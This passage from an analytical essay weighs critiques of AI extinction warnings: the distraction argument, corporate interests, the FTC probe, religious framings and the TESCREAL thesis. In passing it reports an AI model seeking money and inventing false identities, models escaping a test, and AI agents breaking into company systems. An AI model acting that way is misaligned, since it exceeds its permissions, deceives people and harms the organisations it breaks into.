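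Using AI tools may also affect how concerned people are. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who often used them were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. Age could account for some of this difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

The standard sources probably influenced public opinion mostly indirectly. Bostrom and Russell persuaded some of the people who later issued warnings, or gave them arguments, and the donors' money helped to create a profession with jobs in AI companies, universities and government. The books also gave specialists something to talk about. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's "wonderful stories" made the dangers of AGI easy to discuss, but doubted that the greatest risk lay there. Polls can't measure this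 influence, because a respondent who heard about extinction from Hinton on television may never have heard of *Superintelligence*.

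## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms or serve AI companies?

Critics of the warnings about superintelligence say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does and helps AI companies. The charge of distraction has little support as a general claim, because laws and grants dealing with present harms have grown alongside the fear of extinction. It is more plausible for some institutions, since their time and staff are limited. The fear did not originate with AI companies, but critics are partly right about how the companies use it.

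### The distraction argument

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that talk of doom makes AI look so powerful that countries race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

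Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the fear of extinction a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She asked why anyone should trust people who had praised AI's potential and then began warning of its dangers.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say what they think people are overlooking, which is harm that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests. They begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say such estimates come from "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and suspect that powerful people like the estimates because they can imagine themselves as heroes. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams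 in front of his young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a thief. In February 2023, another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

These cases show that the harm is real, but they don't show that senators would have discussed it more if nobody had mentioned doom. Schumer's forum was the eighth of nine and the only one devoted to doomsday scenarios. Earlier forums had covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

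Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks there is no real danger of extinction to weigh against AI's present harms. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts governance. He argues that people who fear it wrongly assume that machine intelligence can become completely general, that machines will have desires of their own, and that great intelligence brings great power. He thinks governments should regulate particular uses of AI instead. But Claude Mythos 5 needed no human-like desires to look for money or invent false identities in the summer of 2026, so his point about desires is less reassuring than it might seem.

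Tech Policy Press's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes the milder complaint that AGI is too poorly defined to guide policy. It cites a poll in which 77 percent of experts favored designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Someone who feared extinction could give the same answer, so the poll doesn't show that these experts consider the fear a distraction.

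*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how worry about one harm takes attention from another. Governments pass only so many laws a year, funders have to choose what to support, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are paying attention to. The remedies can also conflict. Limiting the open release of AI models might help prevent a runaway machine, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The paper doesn't oppose research on extinction, but it objects to making it a global priority and points out that people spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is unlikely.

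In July 2023, the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly objected in *Nature and the Machines* that *Nature*'s editorial had ignored the consequences of being wrong (Price and Connelly, 2023). Their objection is a good reason to spend something on an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or whether the money would come out of work on present harms.

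### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument like this:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
   - it lets companies turn public debate toward future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
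3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so the reasoning is worth checking. Their version of the argument is also harder to defend than it needs to be, because critics could make their case with only one of the four effects.

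Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear does, since it both attracted investors and set off much of the worry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies make AGI central to their pitch to investors. It points to Safe Superintelligence, which was reportedly worth $30 billion within a year of its founder leaving OpenAI. But investors are paying for the promise of a very capable machine, and nobody has shown that they would pay less if companies never mentioned extinction.

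Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives by noting that academics and many others also signed the extinction statement. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries while playing the risks down, so money and power may explain the AI executives' prominence. But a more recent event favours the critics. On 29 September 2026, after weeks of public alarm that may have prompted them to act, representatives of the leading AI companies signed a non-binding pledge at the White House to police themselves. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, observes that the pledge's rules resembled what the companies were already doing.

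There is less evidence that companies steer debate toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that scaring people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters may demand more of it now. In the polls of September 2026, large majorities wanted independent safety standards, which suggests they are right.

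Attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another, though the second premise assumes it does. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argue that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction too. Richards and his co-authors partly agree, since they think research on detecting manipulation by AI would be useful straight away.

### Attention, money and law

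Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms in what people worry about, what newspapers cover, or what governments and donors pay for. The most direct evidence is on individual worry. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction mostly did not reduce concern about present harms.

Topics compete more for news coverage, because a front page has limited room. Extinction made up only a small share of coverage of AI harms up to late 2024, so it can't have displaced much coverage of present harms by then. It could have displaced far more in the autumn of 2026.

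Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an analysis of Google searches from the first wave of alarm in 2023. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after that spring. The analyst used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence, because something the model left out could have driven both kinds of search. The analyst also works in AI governance and feels closer to the people worried about extinction.

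Grants are a more concrete test of whether talk of extinction crowds out work on present harms. The Ford and MacArthur foundations pay for much of that work in the United States, and three organisations received larger grants in 2023 than in 2021.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
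| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

The table divides each grant evenly over the years it covers. Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after that spring's alarm about AI, although a foundation may take months to decide on a grant. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and in October 2025 ten foundations announced a further $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. Donors worried about extinction also spent heavily in this period, so both kinds of funding grew.

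The figures rule out the claim that fear of extinction has caused work on present harms to shrink, but growth in that work can't completely rule out distraction. For example, a legislature could pass ten laws on present AI harms one year and fifteen the next, after a scare about extinction, when it might have passed twenty without the scare.

Legislation shows a similar mixture, though James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, disagrees. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems", and uses American, British and European policy as examples. The table compares what governments did about each kind of risk.

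| Government action | Present harms | Extreme or future risks |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Bias, fraud, privacy, lost jobs | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests |
| California, September 2024 | Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content | He vetoed SB 1047 |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | None |
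| California, autumn 2025 | Safeguards for companion chatbots | Published safety plans from large developers |
| EU AI Act, in force in stages from 2025 | Bans on some uses; rules for AI in hiring and credit | Extra duties for the most capable general models |

O'Sullivan is right that Biden's order placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress then passed a law against one of the harms Bender and Hanna describe, fake nude images that teenagers make of their classmates. California acted on both kinds of risk within weeks.

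Events in Europe give O'Sullivan some support. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit, when the duties for the most capable models had already begun to apply. Critics had feared this order of priorities. But the Commission was responding to missing technical standards and complaints about cost, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the delay.

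Britain is the best example of distraction from present harms. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. The government also set up a taskforce on advanced AI, which became today's AI Security Institute. When the government gave the institute that name in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its stated reasons were crime and national security, so concern about extinction was at most part of the cause. Still, an expert who is testing whether models can help with biological weapons isn't auditing the software that decides who gets a loan. The distraction argument is convincing for bodies like this one, which have a fixed staff and a mandate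 that leaves present harms to someone else.

### Do the warnings help the companies?

The second charge starts from the fact that many of the people warning about superintelligence are trying to build it. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. O'Sullivan argues that executives make themselves look like humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that, as they present it, requires enormous investment and little regulation. Swoboda and colleagues report David Thorstad's argument that companies can look responsible by worrying about the distant future while doing little about the harm they cause now.

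Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public provides some evidence on whether talk of extinction serves AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. The rocket company SpaceX's earlier filing had 38 out of more than 250. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out, so the warning itself is hardly advertising. But Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the danger, which makes the danger a reason to invest.

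Warnings might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford. If a safety rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 percent. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and the strictest duties in California's later law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The worry is stronger for limits on open models, because small companies and universities often build on models that others give away.

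AI companies and their backers have both called for regulation and fought it, which doesn't fit a simple plan to win protection through regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. They would have no reason to do that if they expected fear to produce only laws that helped them. Altman's record better supports the accusation that an executive can gain a reputation for responsibility by asking for regulation in general and then resist a particular bill.

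Some critics doubt that the executives believe what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. The usual reply is that a less careful rival would carry on. That reply could be sincere, but as O'Sullivan points out, every company can use it to justify going faster.

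In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna accept that some signatories are genuinely worried but accuse others of "a running of the con". They also write that nearly all "AI Doomers" consider AI development good on balance. That is true of many company executives, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development stopped everywhere, or of Jacob Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned.

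AI companies didn't invent the fear. Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines 50 years before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The warnings partly influenced the companies, since Musk and Altman had both praised Bostrom's book before they helped to found OpenAI with the stated aim of making AI safe for everyone. Critics can fairly complain that the warnings encouraged some people to build the thing they feared, which is different from claiming that the companies made up the warnings to sell it.

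AI executives have used the distraction argument too. Nick Clegg made it while a senior executive at Meta, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google. A company that wants to avoid a ban on its most advanced products benefits if people think talk of extinction is silly. Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't show whether the danger is real.

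Bender and Hanna have since turned their criticism on politicians. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (May 2026), they mocked a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Max Tegmark. Four months later, Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence. It may be a bad bill, but a ban is unlikely to serve AI companies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

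The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is a useful test of whether talk of extinction serves AI companies, because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, believes it does. According to Walker, Ferguson said that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat", which would keep smaller competitors from catching up. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products.

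Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas. On 26 October, the day Anthropic made its pitch to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

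The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped a test, and well before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have started it. The agency is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices, which doesn't depend on belief in superintelligence. By early December it had announced no penalty.

The investigation is also evidence against the distraction argument. The FTC's demands covered privacy and marketing as well as security incidents, which included AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. On the day the FTC sent the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Officials were pursuing familiar consumer complaints even when alarm about extinction was at its height. The break-ins are hard to assign to either side of the argument,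 because they had already harmed companies and were also what people worried about losing control of AI had warned of.

Ferguson could still be right about what the companies hoped to gain, because a company can seek protection from competitors and still receive a subpoena. But an executive risks very little by issuing a general warning about humanity's future, and the warning may help to raise money, whereas the FTC's demands could force a company to open its records and redesign its products. The charge that extinction warnings serve corporate interests is therefore most convincing when a company issues such a warning but resists the rules that would follow from it.

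## Is "apocalyptic" a fair description of these works?

Several of these works are apocalyptic in the everyday sense, because they describe the end of humanity. They fit the religious scholars' sense of the word less well. A religious apocalypse is unavoidable and leads to a better world, whereas Bostrom, Russell and most later authors describe a disaster that people can still prevent. Critics who call the fear religious often also mean that people hold it for reasons other than evidence. That may be true of some believers, but the danger could still be real.

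### What scholars of religion mean by the word

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, define an apocalypse in the strict sense as a written account of a divine revelation. The best-known example is the Book of Revelation. Such texts describe a corrupt present order that will soon end and a pure one to come, in which those who reach it will have a transformed existence. Geraci and Robinson note that people now use the word for the end of the world by any cause, including nuclear war.

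Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, found the same pattern in popular books about robots and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he argued that their writers felt trapped by the limits of the body and hoped to escape them. His 2010 book of the same title drew on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online game Second Life. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both looked forward to superhuman machines. The table adds the later warnings to his comparison.

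| Mark | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Warnings about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divided world | A corrupt earth and a perfect heaven | Slow, mortal bodies and fast, lasting machines | Mostly absent |
| An imminent end | God will soon intervene | Computers improve exponentially until they far surpass people | Soon in *AI 2027*; no firm date in Bostrom or Russell |
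| A new world | The New Jerusalem | Machine intelligence spreads across the universe | The reward for avoiding the catastrophe |
| Transformed people | The righteous live in purified bodies | People upload their minds into machines | Possible in Bostrom; not part of Russell's proposal |

The warnings differ most from the older stories in their account of the new world. In Revelation, the New Jerusalem follows the destruction, so a believer can look forward to the end. In Bostrom and Russell, the good future comes only if humanity avoids destruction.

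Geraci's book was therefore mostly about hope, so it is only indirect evidence about the fear of extinction. In a later book, excerpted in ThePrint, he calls Hollywood's end-of-the-world films "eschatological" (concerned with the last things) rather than apocalyptic, because no better world follows. By that standard, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also eschatological rather than apocalyptic.

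People often confuse the fear that machines might destroy humanity with the hope that people will use technology to become superintelligent themselves. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, blamed the word "singularity", which writers use for both. He complained that critics dismissed both as the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Eden was not neutral, since the board of his think tank included a researcher from Bostrom's institute. But the distinction is sound, because refuting Kurzweil's claims about uploading minds does not refute Russell's argument about machines with badly chosen objectives.

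At a transhumanist conference in Britain, the anthropologist Beth Singler met people who hoped that technology would end suffering and death. On LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, she found people who feared that machines would dominate humanity. Singler argues that anxiety underlies the hope as well as the fear, because people who long for a transformed future are unhappy with the present.

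Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the pursuit of human-level AI to a millenarian project (one that awaits a total transformation of the world) because the goal always seems to lie in the future. The comparison has become less apt since then, because AI systems have taken over parts of AI research, while people waiting for the Second Coming have seen no such partial fulfilment.

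### How the works compare

*The Singularity Prophets*, in Current Affairs, accuses Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell of offering humanity only "rapture or ruin", and quotes all three. The table pairs these and other quotations from the standard sources with the parts of each author's work that least fit that description.

| Author | Closest to an apocalypse | Furthest from one |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Controlling superintelligence is "probably the last challenge we will ever face" | Many of his points are "probably wrong" |
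| Tegmark | AI could be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" | He describes twelve futures, many of them mixed |
| Russell | Safe AI would bring "almost unimaginable benefits" | The risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable" |
| Ord | His title puts humanity on the edge of a precipice | The evidence is "far from watertight" |
| Carlsmith | Nearly all of humanity could lose power for good | His estimate varied "depending on my mood" |
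| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Rogue AIs" are one of four kinds of danger | The risks are "serious but not insurmountable" |
| Bengio and colleagues | The worst outcome is "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" | They ask for licences and safety budgets |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | This happens only if somebody builds the machine |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 | Humanity survives one of the two endings |

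These works most resemble apocalyptic writing in their total stakes, since every author in the table considers a loss that humanity could never recover from. Many also think there is little time to act. Bostrom once compared humanity to a school bus speeding down a mountain road with nobody in the driver's seat. Several describe an enormous reward as well as the disaster, though *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says much more about the disaster.

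The "rapture or ruin" charge is only half fair. It fits Tegmark's slogan but not his book, which describes twelve futures. *Current Affairs* quotes a passage from Russell as an example, but that passage also includes a third possibility, in which people survive but become "gradually enfeebled" as they leave more and more to machines. The magazine makes a better point about Bostrom's many qualifiers, which protect him from criticism but which readers lose sight of once they are absorbed in the frightening scenario.

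The feared machine also has some of the attributes of God. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the vision as one of a "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity", and says that people who hold it "mean the words they use". The description fits the machine in Bostrom's fast takeoff reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for Ord and Carlsmith, whose machines gain power by ordinary means such as hacking, money and persuasion.

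Apocalyptic writers usually describe an evil enemy, and the comparison fails on this point. Eden stresses that serious authors attribute the danger to indifference, not malice. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, is not part of a cosmic war between good and evil.

### Can people prevent it?

An interview with Soares was titled *How to Stop an AI Apocalypse*, which would make no sense if "apocalypse" had its strict meaning, because people cannot stop God's final judgement. Religion News Service sees a similarity between religious and AI predictions, because both tend to include a condition: some will be spared if they are faithful, or if people align AI with human values. But faith determines who survives the end of the world, whereas alignment, or a decision not to build superintelligence, determines whether the world ends at all.

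The story of Jonah is a closer biblical parallel. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in 40 days, the people repent, and God spares the city. Yudkowsky and Soares want their warning to have the same effect, with people acting on it so that the disaster it predicts never happens.

Lewis makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, an essay for the online magazine *Spiked*. He thinks the pessimists treat machines as agents and people as "passive objects", and have lost faith in human power to shape technology. This is hard to reconcile with the open letter of March 2023, one of his examples, which asked laboratories for a pause they could have agreed to. His criticism better fits AI executives who say that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do.

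However, a call to action does not by itself make a movement secular. Geraci and Robinson's symposium came out of a 2018 conference on the lawns of the Panacea Society in Bedford, England. The society had believed the site was the original Garden of Eden, and from 1919 its members awaited the return of Christ. Meanwhile, they campaigned for England's bishops to open a sealed box of prophecies, and posted squares of linen to thousands of correspondents, who were to infuse tap water with the linen and drink it as a cure for all ills.

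The remedies in the AI literature differ in that outsiders can test whether they work. Other researchers could check the proof behind Russell's off-switch argument and find where it fails, and Anthropic could measure whether its training worked.

Probabilities are a less reliable sign of secular thinking. Carlsmith invited readers to dispute his premises one at a time, which few prophets have done. But a number can also make a guess seem more authoritative than it is, and many people in effect took Hinton's 10 percent on trust.

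### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a different account, based on the history of the people involved. They argue that one family of movements drives both the race to build AGI and the fear of it. They call this family TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven members:

- Transhumanism seeks to enhance human beings through technology.
- Extropianism was an early organised form of transhumanism.
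- Singularitarianism expects superhuman intelligence to transform the world.
- Cosmism imagines people merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism is the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to find the best ways of doing good.
- Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

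Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises a 2024 paper of the same title by Gebru and Torres. Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, reporting on funding, and histories of eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They concluded that the seven TESCREAL movements share a history, discriminatory attitudes, great influence in the technology industry, and a belief in both utopia and apocalypse. In their view, these are "two sides of the same coin", because the machine that could solve every problem could also kill everybody.

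Much of the evidence concerns overlapping people and money. Torres, who wrote Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the early Extropian movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Elon Musk shared a paper of Bostrom's with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". Gebru and Torres say that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

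These ties help to explain why people who disagree bitterly about AI often talk alike. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks developing AI is a moral obligation. Brennan criticizes the thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* but accepts that both men assume AI will transform the future and believe that minds descended from ours should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be more striking to a medieval peasant than their disagreements.

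Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. The definition makes this easy to do, because Torres counts as a "TESCREAList" anyone with links to more than one of the seven, and two people might both qualify without having any of the seven in common. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

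Three of the most prominent people who give the warning fit the thesis badly. Russell spent decades in mainstream AI research, and *Current Affairs* reports that he thinks copying human brains into computers is "obviously a bad idea". Hinton and Bengio built their reputations on neural networks, and the *Current Affairs* article, from about 2020, lists Bengio among the researchers who considered superintelligence a minor concern. *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (People of Color in Tech, 2023) reports that when Bengio changed his mind in 2023, Gebru wrote that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom. By that test, anyone who accepts a member's argument becomes a member, so no expert could agree with Bostrom and still count as independent.

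Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working towards AGI don't share these views. Such people are therefore not counterexamples to their thesis, but the concession also narrows it. The thesis can help explain where the idea came from and who paid to spread it, but not why someone with no stake in the movements would come to believe it.

### Is longtermism the real motive?

Torres considers longtermism a major reason for the alarm. If Bostrom's 10^58 future lives all count, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of the tragedy of extinction. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recalls having been a "true believer" in longtermism, and now fears that it could justify almost anything. One of Torres's examples is Yudkowsky, who, when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, answered that if enough survived to rebuild, "there’s still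 a chance of reaching the stars someday".

Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls that movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She says its leaders won respectability by turning transhumanism's optimism into concern about safety. The emphasis did change, but people who come to see a danger in something they once wanted would make the same change without meaning to deceive anyone.

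People need longtermism to fear AI only if they think the disaster is extremely unlikely. With about eight billion people alive today, a 10 percent chance that AI kills them all amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance to 80 million. Either would be among the worst dangers in the world, even without counting future people. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss among the living would be eight people, and almost nobody would make it a priority for their sake alone.

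Even tiny risks matter much more if future people are counted. Bostrom once considered a 1 percent chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives. On that assumption, a one-in-a-billion risk to that future would mean an expected loss of 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−9 = 10^41 lives. *Current Affairs* compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it wise to believe in God.

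Brennan replies that hardly anybody worried about AI thinks the chance is one in a billion. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This argument is right about people such as Hubinger, who think the danger is large and close. It is less convincing for the early years, when the danger looked remote and concern for the distant future gave people a reason to study it.

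### The review of 81 papers

Whereas Gebru and Torres studied the movements around AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions in academic writing in *AI going rogue?*. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large research databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction".

| Stage | Papers left |
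|---|---|
| Results from both databases | 233 |
| After removing 45 duplicates | 188 |
| After checking the abstracts | 110 |
| After reading the full papers | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found that many authors describe AI in human terms, as a rival that has to beat people at games and tests. A considerable proportion also assume that machines will become conscious or self-aware, and one expects an AI to become aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues find an "almost messianic confidence" in some of this work.

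These works also often give numbers, many with little support. One paper proposes 5 percent as the minimum level of AI risk that people should accept. The guesses are not always alarming, as another paper suggests that language models could help reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make authors look like experts on the future and create pressure to act.

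Their most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, investment, politics or company ownership on which any future AI depends. The exceptions include Thorstad, who points to physical limits on computing, and a paper that compares the global market to a runaway machine.

The criticism of human-like language is fair for papers that treat consciousness as the point at which AI becomes dangerous, since a machine can pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. But the review describes its findings with words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 20 of the 81 papers or 60. The sample also includes work by critics of the idea, and an earlier article by Torres, which Bareis and colleagues use as an example of the story that AI might suddenly escape control.

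More importantly, the sample consists of journal articles and leaves out the books, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to the standard sources. Russell, for instance, gave no probability of catastrophe, and his coffee robot doesn't need a human-like wish to live. *AI 2027*, published after the search, starts from a forecast of the world's supply of chips, and Hendrycks and Bengio both write at length about competition between companies.

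The search also came nearly two years before the incidents of summer 2026. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers should put first. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that much of the peer-reviewed literature had argued its case poorly by 2024, though its predictions may still come true.

### Would a religious origin make the claim false?

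The main reply to all these critics is that an idea's origin or resemblance to a religious story doesn't show that it is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomical observations later showed that the theory, now known as the Big Bang, was broadly right. Similarly, Julian Huxley's presidency of the British Eugenics Society is part of the history of transhumanism, but it has no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

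Resemblance can still be a reason for caution. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so anyone who predicts it again should have unusually good evidence. That record is a little less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. A familiar story may also distort judgement. The forum paper *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* suggests that religious narratives led Ord to overstate the danger of AI compared with climate change. That is possible, but showing it requires finding the mistake in his estimate. The paper's comparison also includes climate scientists, whose warnings can sound just as apocalyptic even though they are based on measurements.

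Brennan adds that a resemblance to religion need not be sinister, since atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world. A scholar of religion writing in The Immanent Frame, in *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), is also wary of debunking, and argues that efforts to rescue people from a delusion usually obscure more than they reveal. The scholar asks instead what makes the dream attractive, and finds an answer in the idea that humanity has a destiny to fulfil.

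The religious reading is most useful in helping to explain why warnings about superintelligence spread so much more easily than warnings about other dangers. A story with one villain, a deadline and everybody's life at stake is easier to retell than one about a biased credit score. Religion News Service adds that a prediction of the end can comfort believers, because it puts them on the side of whoever has the power to bring it about. Singler and Watts observe that groups awaiting salvation have flourished in times of social stress. This may be relevant to the anxiety of autumn 2026, though almost any period has enough stress to fit the pattern.

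This explanation explains attention better than it explains action. Warnings about existential risk did worst in the Centre for Future Generations' message test. A faith that promised its followers a place in a new world ought to have done better, because people who heed the warning about superintelligence can hope only that the present world will continue.
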